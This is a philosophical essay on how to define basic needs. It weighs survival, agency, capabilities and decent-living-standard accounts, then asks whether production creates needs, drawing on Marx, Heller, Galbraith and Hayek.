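Everyone eventually dies, so a claim that something is necessary for survival has to specify a period. A person can live for only days without water, but for months without vitamin C. The choice of period matters most for things that change the odds of survival. Suppose a poor diet raises the chance of dying in any year from 1 to 2 per cent. After one year, 98 per cent of people on the poor diet are still alive, compared with 99 per cent on a better one. After 30 years, the figures are 55 and 74 per cent. The better diet is clearly important, but it was not strictly necessary for surviving 30 years, because more than half the people on the poor diet did so.

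We could say instead that people need whatever improves their chance of survival by a certain amount over a certain period. Physiological evidence can show how much a diet improves that chance, but not how much improvement is enough or whether to measure it over one year or 30.

Allen points out that if a poverty line were the lowest income on which anyone could survive, nobody could be living below it. He sets his line higher, so that people can survive below it but still be deprived. When he does speak of survival, he means the survival of the species, which requires adults to have the energy to work and children to have enough to grow. But a population can survive even if many of its members die young, so its survival doesn't show whether a particular child has enough food.

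The survival test also doesn't guarantee that basic needs will be few or cheap to meet. A patient with a rare disease may need a drug costing millions to live another year, and by this test that need is as basic as the need for bread. Pölzler discusses this as the "black hole" problem. If meeting basic needs always came first, a government might have to spend almost everything on a few patients and build nothing that would benefit anyone else.

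### Different bodies and different work

The cheapest adequate diets in INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) cost $1.47 a day for a woman aged 25 to 50 and $1.78 for a man. Ravallion notes that official requirements are averages and that some people live healthy, normal lives on less. If a researcher uses an average of 2,000 kilocalories as the cutoff, they will count someone who needs 1,800 and eats 1,900 as hungry, but miss someone who needs 2,300 and eats 2,100.

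McLeod holds that needs are the same for all human beings only when we describe them abstractly. Everyone needs nutrition, but a pregnant woman and a middle-aged man with a heart condition need different food, and only a few people need dialysis. This variation makes needs harder to measure but not indeterminate, because a general rule can still determine how much a person requires from their body and circumstances.

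Work is a more awkward case, because production largely determines what work people do. A docker needs more food than a clerk, and he may need less if a crane replaces him. Allen puts an upper bound on this effect by comparing a society in which every man does strenuous work with one in which half do moderate work and half do light work. The average requirement differs by about 250 kilocalories per person per day. So what firms produce, and how, affects how much food energy people need. The docker will lose weight without the extra food, even if we call it a functional need that comes with his job. The definition still doesn't mention production, because it only has to mention how much energy his body uses.

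### Bodies that get used to less

Bodies also respond to shortage. In an experiment in Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys and his colleagues cut the food of 36 healthy volunteers roughly in half for nearly six months. The men lost about a quarter of their weight, their metabolism slowed, and they became weak, depressed and obsessed with food. None of them died, so if the test is survival for six months, they had enough to eat.

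The Indian statistician P. V. Sukhatme argued from the 1970s onwards that standard methods exaggerated hunger. He observed that a person's intake varies from week to week even when their weight and work stay the same, and took this to show that the body adjusts how efficiently it uses food. If intake averages 2,400 kilocalories with a standard deviation of 350, then someone eating 1,700 is still within two standard deviations of the average. Sukhatme thought that only people below a limit of this kind were clearly undernourished. (Allen thinks that a diet Sukhatme had recommended earlier was probably the basis of India's first poverty line, in 1962.)

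A person who eats 1,700 calories a day one week and 3,100 the next averages 2,400, and can draw on body fat in the lean week. Such variation does not show that anyone could stay healthy on 1,700 indefinitely. To show that, Sukhatme would have needed evidence from people who stayed at the low level for a long time without losing weight, becoming less active or falling ill.

In the early 1980s, the economist David Seckler argued that many children whom nutritionists classed as mildly or moderately malnourished were "small but healthy". In his view, they had grown less because they had less food, and their smaller bodies now needed less. Critics such as the nutritionists C. Gopalan and Reynaldo Martorell answered that the poor diets and infections that stop children growing also damage them in other ways. Small women also face greater risks in childbirth.

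Seckler was right that a smaller adult uses less energy, and official methods allow for this by calculating basal metabolism from body size. But if two populations have the same genes and one has been underfed for generations, its people will be shorter, and a formula based on their actual heights will give them a lower food requirement. Their bodies have adapted to having less food, as the underfed woman's preferences did when she stopped wanting more. Current requirements would then depend causally on what people could get in the past.

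We can avoid this by asking what a child needs to grow as well-nourished children do. That standard is reasonable, but it is no longer about survival. A stunted child may live to 70, so we can say he needed more food only if we also say that his growth mattered or that he was harmed in some other way.

### Pain, disability and isolation

A surgeon could save the man with the infected leg by amputating it. If survival is all that counts, the man doesn't need the antibiotic, but almost everyone will think he does. The survival test has the same problem with vitamin A. A lack of it can cause night blindness, and Allen wonders whether most people would consider that serious enough to pay to prevent it. Whatever they would pay, a person can live with night blindness for many years.

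Similarly, a prisoner in solitary confinement may have enough food, water and warmth to live for decades despite being isolated. Pölzler reports wide agreement that some basic needs go beyond survival, including learning, clothing and aspects of health that do not affect lifespan. The survey participants who connected basic needs with flourishing would presumably agree.

A defender could reply that pain, disability and isolation often shorten lives, so friendship and education may turn out to be survival needs if we count small changes in the risk of death over a whole lifetime. But such a long and sensitive test would also count nearly everything that affects health, including income, as a basic need, while under a short-term test solitary confinement would deprive people of no basic need. The longer test would count friendship as a need only if it prolongs life. If researchers discovered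 that lonely people live as long as everyone else, it would follow that people don't need company.

### Do survival needs give reasons?

McLeod keeps claims about survival needs free of value judgements, but this makes it less clear why anyone should meet such needs. Philosophers who call claims about needs "normative" might mean that such a claim expresses a command or the speaker's approval, or that it is true only relative to some standard of goodness, such as health. McLeod rejects both views for survival needs. "Normative" might also mean that the claim can justify an action, and McLeod leaves open whether survival needs are normative in this sense. Someone could agree that a starving person needs food and still hold that only beliefs and desires can be reasons. McLeod adds that if survival needs do justify actions, then value depends on need and not the other way round.

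Theories that give basic needs priority require a firmer answer. Pölzler takes them to assume that an unmet basic need gives a reason by itself, whatever anyone's goals are. People's starvation would then give the Austrian government some reason to enable them to eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the need has to be unmet now. Everyone needs sleep, but that need gives nobody a reason to offer a bed to someone who has just woken from a good night's rest.

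It is hard to deny that starvation gives others a reason to help. But starving is also painful and frightening, so the example doesn't show that the reason comes from the need to survive. A survival need also can't be enough by itself to give others a reason to help, since bindweed needs water to survive and a gardener has no reason to water it.

Suppose there is enough of a drug for only one of two patients. Without it, one will die six days sooner, and the other will live for 40 years in severe pain. Only the first needs the drug to survive, yet many people would give it to the second. Their choice makes more sense if the reason to help comes from how bad it is for a person to go without something than if it comes from survival itself. Death is usually among the worst things that can happen to a person, which would explain why survival needs are so often urgent, but 40 years of severe pain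 may be worse than losing six days of life.

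## Agency and social participation as the test

Several philosophers define basic needs as whatever people must have to act and to take part in social life, which is more than they need to stay alive. A person can survive forty years of severe pain, for example, but the pain may leave them unable to hold a job, bring up a child or follow a conversation. How much people need beyond survival depends on what they have to be able to do.

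### Four social roles

In *Meeting Needs*, Braybrooke (1987) set out to answer critics, led by economists, who thought that "need" was too fluid, too narrow, or no more useful than "preference". By his test, something is a basic need if a person could not act as a citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people need whatever gives them a genuine choice of taking on these roles, so the test does not imply that everyone should have children or a job.

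Braybrooke compared several earlier lists of needs and kept what the four roles require over a lifetime. His list has a life-supporting relation to the environment, whatever keeps the body intact (such as food, water, exercise and rest), companionship, education, social acceptance, sexual activity, recreation, and freedom from harassment, which includes not being continually frightened. He called these "course-of-life" needs, and he called a sculptor's need for marble "adventitious" because it comes with a project that most people never take up.

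Isolation is easier to explain by this test than by survival, because a prisoner in solitary confinement cannot look after a child or do most kinds of work. Amputation is harder to explain, because a clerk who loses a leg can still vote, raise children, run a home and do his job. The four roles alone therefore don't explain why the man with the infected leg needs the antibiotic. Braybrooke's list covers his case only because it separately includes keeping the body intact.

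The test also goes wrong for people who couldn't fill the roles no matter what they had. A woman with a severe brain injury can't work with or without a newspaper, but taken literally, the test makes the newspaper one of her basic needs because she can't work without it. Wiggins avoided this mistake by requiring at least one future in which the person escapes harm, but similarly requiring a future in which she fills the roles would leave her with no basic needs. Braybrooke could say that his list covers what people typically need and that she needs those things too. That seems true, but then she can't need food because it enables her to work.

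### Health and autonomy

The medical ethicist Len Doyal and the social policy scholar Ian Gough wanted a test that did not name any roles. Gough (2003), in *Lists and thresholds*, summarises the argument of their 1991 book, which Soper had reviewed. It goes roughly like this:

1. Serious harm is a fundamental disablement in pursuing one's vision of the good. People form an idea of what they can do by dealing with others, so this kind of harm also obstructs them in taking part in social life.
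2. To do anything at all, in any culture, a person must have a living, working body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Physical health and autonomy are therefore the two basic needs.
3. The goods that secure health and autonomy differ between cultures but have some useful characteristics in common. Cuisines vary, for example, but they all supply energy. Doyal and Gough call these shared characteristics "intermediate needs".
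4. No society can go on meeting its members' needs unless it organises production, reproduction, the passing on of culture and political authority.

Doyal and Gough ask what a person must have to pursue any "vision of the good", so their account of harm does not depend on anybody's particular plans. This avoids the trouble that the plan of life caused for Miller's early definition of harm. The sculptor needs marble for the life he has in mind, while a nurse and a farmer do not, but all three need a mind that can make decisions.

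Autonomy in this sense depends on a person's mental health, her understanding of her own culture, and her opportunities to do things that matter in her society. Doyal and Gough identify poor mental health by its symptoms. They accept that people in different cultures experience and explain depression differently, but think that hopelessness, indecision, a sense of futility and lack of energy are part of it everywhere. Psychiatrists could in principle show that this is wrong.

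Doyal and Gough list eleven intermediate needs. Six mainly serve health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, safe surroundings, health care, and safe birth control and childbearing. The other five mainly serve autonomy: a secure childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security and education. They drew on medical and social science to decide what belongs on the list, and on anthropology to check that it holds across cultures. They also thought experts should have to test their conclusions against the experience of the people concerned.

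Doyal and Gough leave out sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. Braybrooke includes sexual activity, perhaps because people usually become parents that way. Doyal and Gough don't seem to apply their rule evenly, since they include birth control even though a celibate monk can be healthy and autonomous without it. They could reply that birth control protects health in every culture, even if not for every person. But then they would have to explain why sexual relationships don't qualify on similar grounds.

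They also argue that other people have a duty to meet these needs. Every social group expects things of its members, and it is inconsistent to impose a duty on someone who cannot carry it out, so the group must see that she has what she needs to do so. This argument does not fully establish a duty to meet needs, because the group could also avoid the inconsistency by releasing her from her duty. For example, a village could stop expecting anything of a starving woman and still leave her without food.

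### Being able to act at all

Gough has since written that all theoretical accounts of need include a need for personal autonomy. The accounts differ over how much autonomy a person needs. David Copp ties basic needs to a minimal kind of autonomy, roughly the ability to form one's own values and live by them. Gillian Brock argues that to deliberate and choose, a person needs some physical and mental health, enough security to act, enough understanding of the options, some autonomy, and decent relations with at least a few other people. She includes relationships because people develop and keep the other four through them.

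These accounts do not mention jobs, homes or children, so they apply to a hermit as easily as to a householder. But a man with advanced dementia still needs relief from pain, even though he may never weigh up a decision again. Felipe would live in moderate pain without his transplant, but he would still be able to choose. If agency were the only test, neither would need treatment for the pain itself.

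### A decent life in a particular society

In books published in 1999 and 2007, Miller revised his earlier definition of harm to say that a person is harmed if she can't live a minimally decent life in her society. Basic needs, such as food, are what a person must have for a decent life in any society, while societal needs are what she must have for one in her own. Literacy, for example, is a societal need in any technologically advanced society. Miller argues that this variation between societies does not make claims about needs any less objective.

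We can compare the four accounts by asking whether two women need to be able to read. One herds goats in a community that has no writing. The other cleans offices in a modern city.

| Account | Does the herder need literacy? | Does the cleaner need literacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Braybrooke | No, she can fill all four roles without it | Yes, to deal with contracts, ballots, bills and school letters |
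| Doyal and Gough | No, though she needs someone to teach her about her culture | Yes, as the local form of basic education |
| Copp and Brock | No | Only if she can't understand her options without it |
| Miller | No, it is not a basic need | Yes, as a societal need |

The accounts differ more if the cleaner has a phone that reads every document aloud and writes down what she says. She can then understand her options, so by Brock's test she no longer needs to read. Braybrooke would probably agree, provided the phone lets her do all the tasks. Miller might disagree, because if people in her city look down on adults who can't read, she may fall short of a decent life there even though she can complete every form.

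The table also oversimplifies the herder's case. Doyal and Gough describe a higher level of autonomy, which they call critical autonomy, at which people can compare their culture's rules with those of other cultures and try to change their own. A herder could learn about other cultures from travellers, but she would learn far more from books. So she may need literacy for critical autonomy but not for the lower level.

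Some of the disagreement is about words. We could say that both women need to understand their surroundings and communicate with the people they deal with, and that literacy is a satisfier of this need in the city. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly describes literacy as a specification, for the modern world, of a more general capability. But the accounts still disagree about how well someone has to understand her surroundings.

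### Whether "worker" brings production back in

Read broadly, Braybrooke's test mentions production as an activity, but not what people produce, how much of it, or what they buy. The word "worker" seems to keep the test from being an independent definition, because a worker is someone who produces things, and "householder" may assume an economy in which families run separate homes. But both words can be read more broadly. A worker can be anyone who contributes to what the group lives on, including a herder or a person who cooks for others, and every lasting society needs such people. (Doyal and Gough took their four conditions for a lasting society, including production, from Braybrooke.)

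The difficulty returns when we ask how much of something a worker needs. A few years of school may be enough where most jobs are on farms, but not where most employers want people who can use spreadsheets. How much education a worker needs therefore depends on the jobs on offer, which depend on what firms make and how they make it. So some of the thresholds on Braybrooke's list depend on output, even though the list itself can be independent of it.

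Gough holds that people can never meet their needs independently of society, but that we must still conceive of needs independently of any particular society. This matches the distinction between causal and definitional independence. We can define a functioning body, or the ability to make a decision, without mentioning employers. The opportunities that Doyal and Gough include in autonomy are different. Gough admits that even the most oppressed people make choices. A slave who decides which row to hoe first is an agent in the minimal sense, so the bare ability to choose is too low a standard.

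We could raise the standard by adding freedom from coercion, still without mentioning the economy. The slave would then count as having an unmet need, but a man in a town where the only factory has closed would not, even if he has nothing to do that anyone there considers worthwhile, because he is free to do as he likes. To show that he lacks something he needs, we have to specify which activities matter in his society, and in most societies these include work. So bare agency can be defined without reference to production, but largely because it requires so little.

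Miller's societal needs depend on production in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that what is essential for a decent life depends partly on the general standard of living. If most of a town's residents become richer, a family whose income has not changed may fall below the standard for a decent life.

Doyal and Gough also had to say how much health and autonomy is enough. They wanted an optimum rather than a bare minimum, and measured it by the best results any country had achieved, which in the late 1980s were Sweden's. For middle-income countries they used Costa Rica, and for poor ones Sri Lanka. Such a standard is clearly possible to meet, since a country has already met it. But if life expectancy in the leading country rises from 78 to 80 while another country stays at 70, the second country's shortfall grows from 8 years to 10, although nobody there is any sicker.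 Gough concedes that this is hardly the independent threshold he and Doyal set out to find.

For intermediate needs, they chose the smallest amount that produces the best attainable level of health or autonomy. Gough assumes that each extra unit helps less than the one before, until more makes no difference. He also calls the relationship asymptotic, which strictly means that the benefit of an extra unit never quite reaches zero. Suppose a family is ill for 16 days a year with 20 litres of water per person a day, 8 days with 40 litres, 4 days with 60 and 2 days with 80. We can calculate from these figures how much illness each extra 20 litres prevents, but someone still has to decide how much water is enough.

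### Capabilities

Amartya Sen and Nussbaum measure how well people are doing by what they are able to do or be. Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, and "capabilities" for the real opportunities to achieve them. A woman who fasts and a woman who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could eat if she chose to. Gough admits that he and Doyal paid too little attention to this distinction.

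Sen complained in the 1980s that needs theories concentrated on commodities. People differ in what they can do with the same goods. If two neighbours each get a bus pass, but one uses a wheelchair and the buses have steps, that neighbour still can't travel. A government that counted bus passes would conclude that it had met both neighbours' need for transport.

In a 2006 article defending the basic needs approach, Soran Reader replied that its critics had misdescribed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the article to support the point that satisfiers need not be commodities. Early advocates of meeting basic needs in poor countries often included employment, and Braybrooke's list includes companionship and freedom from harassment. The wheelchair user needs to be able to get about, and the bus pass is a satisfier only for people who can board the bus. Reader writes in *A Philosophy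 of Need* that the consensus among philosophers at a conference she organised was that needs matter because they are necessary for a person's "life and activity".

Fardell (2020), in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, adds that people can need to do things and to be free to do them. For example, nobody can learn to read on the cleaner's behalf, so if she needs literacy, she needs time and freedom to study as well as a teacher. He also argues that needs can be ends as well as means. Friendship may be a necessary part of a good life, in which case people need it for its own sake. Fardell grants that Sen's charge fits the development programmes of the time, which in practice focused almost entirely on material goods.

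These replies seem to answer the charge about commodities. Sen's emphasis on choice is harder to assess. A theory of needs can include options that people are free to refuse, but sometimes having a choice has little value. If a village gets clean water, there is no reason to keep the polluted well open so that the villagers can choose between them.

Anyone who switches to capabilities still has to decide which ones are basic. A new model of sports car gives rich people another capability, but poor people lack nothing important without it. Sen therefore separates out "basic capabilities", which are abilities to reach certain levels of elementary and crucially important functionings. Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment.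 Choosing and defending such a list requires saying what people must have for a minimally decent life, which is the same task as defining basic needs.

Nussbaum based her list on Aristotle and revised it after discussions in India and elsewhere. Gough finds it incredible that she ranks concern for other species alongside bodily integrity. He also cites David Clark, who surveyed a township and a village in South Africa and concluded that her list included little or nothing about income, job opportunities or sleep. A list of abilities can therefore be defined without reference to purchases and still omit much of what poor people think they lack.

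### Turning a list into quantities

Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, try to identify the material things people everywhere must have, whatever they want from life, to be healthy and take part in society. They start from Doyal and Gough's basic needs and Nussbaum's capabilities, but a government or aid agency can't directly provide "bodily health" or "affiliation". So they first list the goods and services required, then give physical quantities where they can, and leave details such as diet and clothing to local decisions.

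A good qualifies for the list only if it helps to meet a basic need or capability and does not stop anyone from meeting theirs. It must also be either the only thing that meets some need or the option that a large majority of people own or want in every country where it is available and affordable. Many diets provide enough nutrients and none is a universal favourite, so the standard specifies nutrients rather than meals. Alcohol would fail even if everyone wanted it, because it damages health.

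The standard covers food, refrigeration, solid housing, floor space, lighting, comfortable temperatures, water, toilets, clothing, shared washing machines, health care, clean air, schooling, phones, a television or internet device, transport, and public space where people can gather. The table shows how Rao and Min chose some of the thresholds.

| Item | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Energy, protein, vitamins and minerals, varying with age, sex and activity | Nutritional science and official guidelines |
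| Water | 50 litres per person a day | An earlier estimate of what people use for washing and hygiene |
| Floor space | 30 m² for up to three people and 10 m² for each extra person | A judgement, guided by Asian housing standards and actual homes in India and China |
| Health care | About $450–700 per person a year, adjusted for price levels | Spending in countries that achieve certain life expectancies relatively cheaply |
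| Schooling | 9 years | The lower end of the 9 to 12 years that most countries with a legal minimum require |
| Refrigerator | One of modest size, such as 100 litres | Health, saved time and very widespread ownership |
| Public space | No figure yet | Left to further research |

Of these, food requirements come closest to being measured, although they include margins that nutritionists choose for health and activity. The floor-space figure is mostly a judgement. Overcrowding spreads disease and causes stress, but Rao and Min do not identify an area below which health worsens sharply. They support the figure partly by observing that floor space in middle-class Indian homes levels off at about 10 m² per person. This is evidence of what people buy or rent when they can afford more, and perhaps of how much space cities can supply. The figure of nine years of schooling reflects what legislators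 have decided, and Rao and Min found no clear relationship between education spending and what pupils achieve.

The figure for health care combines measurement and judgement. Rao and Min could find no principled minimum for how long a life should be, so they looked for the range in which countries that spend more also have longer average lives. They found it at a life expectancy of roughly 70 to 75 years and chose it as the standard. Below that range, small amounts of money achieve a lot, and above it extra spending seems to achieve little. But a correlation between countries doesn't show how much of the difference is due to health care, and a life of 76 years is still better than one of 75. The threshold is also an amount of spending, so it would rise if doctors' pay doubled, even if patients needed the same treatment.

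The refrigerator is a clearer case of demand entering the standard. Rao and Min accept that it is hard to argue everyone must have one, since people in many cities can buy fresh food every day. They include it because, above a certain income, over 90 per cent of urban households in countries such as China, India, Brazil and South Africa own one or soon will. This is compatible with definitional independence, because ownership only helps to choose between satisfiers, and the need for safe food is established on other grounds. But a healthy family that shops daily and has no refrigerator then falls short of the standard, mainly because other families have bought one.

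### How many people fall short

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World*, found that more people lack decent living standards than fall below even a medium income poverty line. Hoffmann, Patange and colleagues (2025), in *Subnational survey data reveal persistent gaps in living standards*, used household surveys from 1990 to 2021 to assess ten standards in 75 low- and middle-income countries, with somewhat different indicators from Rao and Min's. In each country's latest survey, 94.9 per cent of households overall lacked at least one of the ten, and 63.6 per cent lacked a third of them. The sample excludes rich countries and some poor ones, so these are not global figures.

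On the separate standards, about 72 per cent of households lacked modern means of cooking and storing food, 68 per cent lacked adequate health care and 55 per cent lacked adequate housing, while 21 per cent had a member with signs of poor nutrition, such as a stunted child or an underweight adult. The nutrition figure measures physical harm that has already happened, while the others measure missing goods and services, which may endanger people without having harmed them yet. Cooking over wood smoke is dangerous enough to count as a threat of serious harm, but a family that only lacks a refrigerator is much less clearly in need. The 94.9 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of households suffering serious harm.

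Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues (2025), in *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, estimated how much more the world would have to build for everyone to have decent living standards. They added up the weight of the buildings, roads, vehicles and machines that existed in 2015, and calculated how much of it people would need to live at that standard. Closing every gap would add about 12 per cent to the material that already existed. At current rates of construction, the gaps could be closed by 2030 if nobody built anything else. If construction continues to favour people who already have enough, closing them could take ten times as much extra material.

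Their average requirement is 38 tons per person, but it ranges from 26 in Bangladesh to 63 in Estonia. The differences come from household size, building methods, diet, how people travel and how far apart they live. Streeck and colleagues calculate that wooden and lightweight buildings would cut the requirement by at least 28 per cent in every region, without lowering the standard of housing. The tonnage therefore depends heavily on how people produce things, even when they need the same service.

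## Whether production creates needs

A country that builds in wood instead of concrete needs different materials to house its people, but they need housing as much as before. Many critics make the stronger claim that production changes the needs themselves. The simplest argument for this is:

1. People need particular goods, such as bread, coats and phones.
2. Which goods exist depends on what people produce.
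3. So what people need depends on what people produce.

This argument confuses needs with satisfiers, the goods that meet them. If local farmers switch from rice to wheat, a woman who lived on rice will have to eat bread, but she will still need the same amount of food energy. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises, which show only that production determines which needed goods people can get. To reach it, we have to add that nobody can need a good that does not exist.

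A better version starts from the working definition of basic need:

1. People have a basic need for something if they will come to serious harm without it.
2. Whether they will come to harm without it depends partly on their surroundings, such as where the shops are and which services still run.
3. Production changes those surroundings.
4. So production can give people basic needs they did not have before.

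This argument challenges the claim that needs arise independently of production, but not the claim that they can be defined independently of it, because its first premise defines a need without mentioning output or purchases.

A defender of causal independence can reply, often rightly, that the underlying need never changed. In the nineteenth century, smoke blocked much of the sunlight in industrial cities, and many children there developed rickets, which cod liver oil can prevent. Children had always needed vitamin D, but the smoke cut off a free source of it, so they had to get it some other way. The need can look new because nobody had noticed it while sunlight was meeting it.

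But the reply can be overused, because we can always describe a need so generally that nothing could change it. "Everyone needs whatever keeps them from serious harm" is true in every economy, but it doesn't help us decide what to provide. The dispute is only interesting for needs specific enough to act on, such as an amount of food or a way of getting to work.

### Marx on hunger

In the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, Marx (1857) argued that production provides the things people consume, shapes how they consume them and creates the desire for them. He granted that "hunger is hunger", but thought that someone who eats cooked meat with a knife and fork has a different hunger from someone who tears at raw meat with hands and teeth. As an example of production creating desire, he said that a work of art creates a public that enjoys art.

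This defends the first premise of the simple argument. If a need is always for a particular thing, consumed in a particular way, then we can't separate needs from satisfiers, and a new satisfier brings a new need with it.

The passage supports this less well than it seems to. Marx calls both states hunger, so they have something in common. Earlier in the same text, he says that all production belongs to some historical period, but he defends talking about "production in general" because the abstraction picks out what production in every period shares. We can defend "the need for food" in the same way. He also thought that needs and production influence each other, and wrote "No production without a need", though he treated production as the dominant influence.

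Relying heavily on the exact wording would be unwise, because the text, also known as the *Introduction to a Contribution to a Critique of Political Economy*, is an unfinished draft. Marx left it out of the book he wrote it for, and it was first published in 1903. In *History, Production and Method in the ‘1857 Introduction’*, Musto calls the notes provisional and controversial and adds that Marx wrote them in barely a week.

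Marx seems to mean mostly felt needs, since he says that people come to need an object by perceiving it. A diner who eats with his fingers may be embarrassed, but he will not be harmed. Cooking is a better example than cutlery. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has argued that our ancestors cooked for so long that human teeth and guts became smaller, and that people now do badly on raw food alone. If he is right, cooking has changed a bodily need rather than a taste.

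Marx had discussed needs in similar terms in the 1840s. In *The Early Marx on Needs*, Chitty takes those writings to mean that people can experience a need only if the corresponding objects are available. For example, someone has to hear music before they can long for it. On this reading, a new object doesn't create a need merely by appearing. Needs, activities and objects develop together, and none has to drive the others. This account is plausible for music, but people can have a need without being able to experience it. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone knew it existed.

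Chitty also rejects the common view that Marx thought capitalism filled people with false needs. He argues that Marx saw the growth and refinement of needs as part of becoming fully human, even though capitalism distorts this process. So someone can accept that production creates needs without regarding those needs as worthless.

### Heller on natural needs

The Hungarian philosopher Ágnes Heller went further in *The Theory of Need in Marx*, published in English in 1976, arguing that even the needs that keep us alive are social and that there is no separate group of natural needs. According to Boltvinik (2018), in *Ágnes Heller y la concepción de las necesidades humanas*, she reasoned that humans, unlike other animals, need heating and clothes to survive, and that the means of meeting a need also change the need, as Marx's example of hunger was meant to show. Heller therefore replaced the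 term "natural needs" with the idea of an existential limit, below which human life cannot continue. Feldman, in *Courage Before the Break*, concludes that for Heller only social needs exist.

Heller denies that any group of needs is untouched by production, which directly challenges the claim that basic needs are causally independent of it. But she accepts that there is a limit below which people die, and this limit can serve as the threshold that a definition of basic need requires. Everyone who survives a northern winter relies on a coat, stove or hut that other people made, but we can specify without mentioning these things how cold a person can get before they die. The weakness of her limit is that it only covers survival.

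Boltvinik thinks Heller exaggerates even about survival. In a 1961 essay, she held that the object of every need is a social product. Air is an obvious counterexample, so she had to say that air is a condition of our existence and not something we need. Boltvinik replies that peasants live partly on air, water and wild food that nobody has produced. In his view, what varies from one society to another is the satisfiers and how people use them.

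Heller places what Marx called "necessary needs" above the limit. A need is necessary if meeting it is part of normal life for a certain class in a certain society. Feldman mentions Marx's example of English workers and their gin. He also reports that for Heller nothing is a luxury in itself. A good is a luxury if it serves only the minority with more money to spend, and it stops being one when it serves most people.

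This definition does refer to purchasing power. If wages double and most families buy a car, cars move from one category to the other, even if every family could already get around well without one. The definition may describe well what people in a class expect, but if we used it to define basic needs, gin would count as one.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacks other economists. He says in the book that their case for ever greater output relied on two assumptions. The first is that as people get richer, their wants do not become noticeably less urgent, or at least that nobody can show that they do. The second is that wants are given, so economists have no reason to ask where they come from.

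Galbraith replied that a want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. As a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. This happens passively when people copy their neighbours, and actively when firms advertise. He concluded that economists cannot defend more production on the grounds that it satisfies wants.

Suppose a man wants four things and owns three. A factory makes the fourth, he buys it, and an advertising campaign makes him want a fifth. If this happens with every purchase, he will always be one short. Galbraith argued that economists could no longer assume that more output leaves people better off, though he did not claim that it never does. A later edition of his book puts American spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion, though Galbraith allowed that not all of this was spent on creating wants.

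Galbraith's argument depends on some needs existing independently of industry, though people sometimes cite him as having shown that industry creates needs. He says that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, and that advertising works only on people who are far from physical want. According to Feldman's short essay *Needs*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse similarly contrasted vital needs for food, clothing and housing with the false needs that consumer society creates. To criticize artificial wants, both men had to have some idea of which needs are not artificial.

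Galbraith's premise that a contrived want can't be urgent is doubtful. He imagines a man who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The example is meant to show that it is foolish to meet demand while ignoring its source. But the injured pedestrians urgently need those beds, even though the doctor who treats them also caused their injuries. It would clearly be better to stop the doctor, but the town needs the beds until someone does.

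Galbraith's premise is more convincing for wants than for needs. A man who loses interest in a new breakfast cereal is no worse off without it, but a pedestrian with a broken leg can't walk, whether or not she cares. So production's role matters when it creates a desire, but not when it creates a danger that can injure people whatever they want.

### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted much of Galbraith's account of where wants come from. He thought that innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. But he objected to the inference that wants are not urgent if they do not originate with the person.

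His best example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and schools teach children to like books. If every want that production creates were unimportant, literature and every other art would be worth very little.

Hayek also attacked the claim that producers create wants, which he thought was ambiguous. Goods on display, advertisements and other people's purchases all influence what someone comes to want, but each firm competes with all the others, so none of them can decide what a particular customer will buy. He admitted that Galbraith's conclusion would have some force if a producer could determine what people want. Hayek seems right about most markets, but Galbraith doesn't need any single firm to have that much power, because his man with five wants will still have one unmet even if fifty firms together created the fifth.

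Hayek is right on the main point that where a want or need came from does not settle how much it matters, and the example of the injured pedestrians also supports this. But he was defending the importance of wants, and something can be important to people without being a basic need. Someone who has never heard of Anthony Trollope may have missed a great deal of pleasure without coming to serious harm.

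Hayek then says that very few needs are "absolute", meaning that they do not depend on our social environment or the example of others, and that we must satisfy them to preserve the individual or the species. These are two different conditions. A pedestrian with a punctured lung may die without a hospital bed, so her need meets the condition about survival, but it does not meet the condition about social environment because a car caused it. Most needs that the stronger argument describes are like hers. Hayek's definition excludes them, which makes it seem that any need outside a few natural ones is social and optional.

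He also recalls Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. He uses this example to show that people can spend unwisely and still have important unmet needs. It also poses a problem for Ravallion's method of setting a poverty line, which assumes that people need whatever they go short of food to buy.

### A diabetic in 1900

Children who developed type 1 diabetes in 1900 usually died within a year or two. Insulin would have saved them, but it was not available until 1922. Did these children need insulin even though no one could yet produce it?

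Culyer says he finds it hard to conceive of a need for an ineffective means, so people can need only what works. This is sensible in some cases. Doctors in 1900 gave some diabetics opium, which did not keep them alive, and it would be strange to say that the patients needed it. But "effective" could mean either that a treatment would work if the patient had it or that somebody can supply it. Insulin was effective in 1900 only in the first sense, because nobody could yet supply it. Health planners who define need as capacity to benefit usually have available treatments in mind, so by their definition diabetic children in 1900 had no need for treatment.

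The other possible answer is that the illness itself is the need. The two answers give different counts of unmet need. Suppose a town has ten diabetic children in 1900 and ten in 1925, and six of the second group get insulin. Unmet need has risen from zero to four if need requires an available treatment, but has fallen from ten to four if the illness is the need. The second count seems to describe what happened better, since six children are alive who would have died without insulin.

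The first count is still useful to someone with a budget. A hospital manager in 1900 could not help the ten children by recording that they needed a cure, and might have saved other patients with the same money. Culyer and Adam Wagstaff later proposed measuring a patient's need for health care as the spending required to use up their capacity to benefit. If the price of insulin halves, a diabetic's need for health care falls by this measure, although he has to inject as much as before. A need defined this way depends on production because its definition mentions cost. But it is a need for resources, and the need for health doesn't have to be defined the same way.

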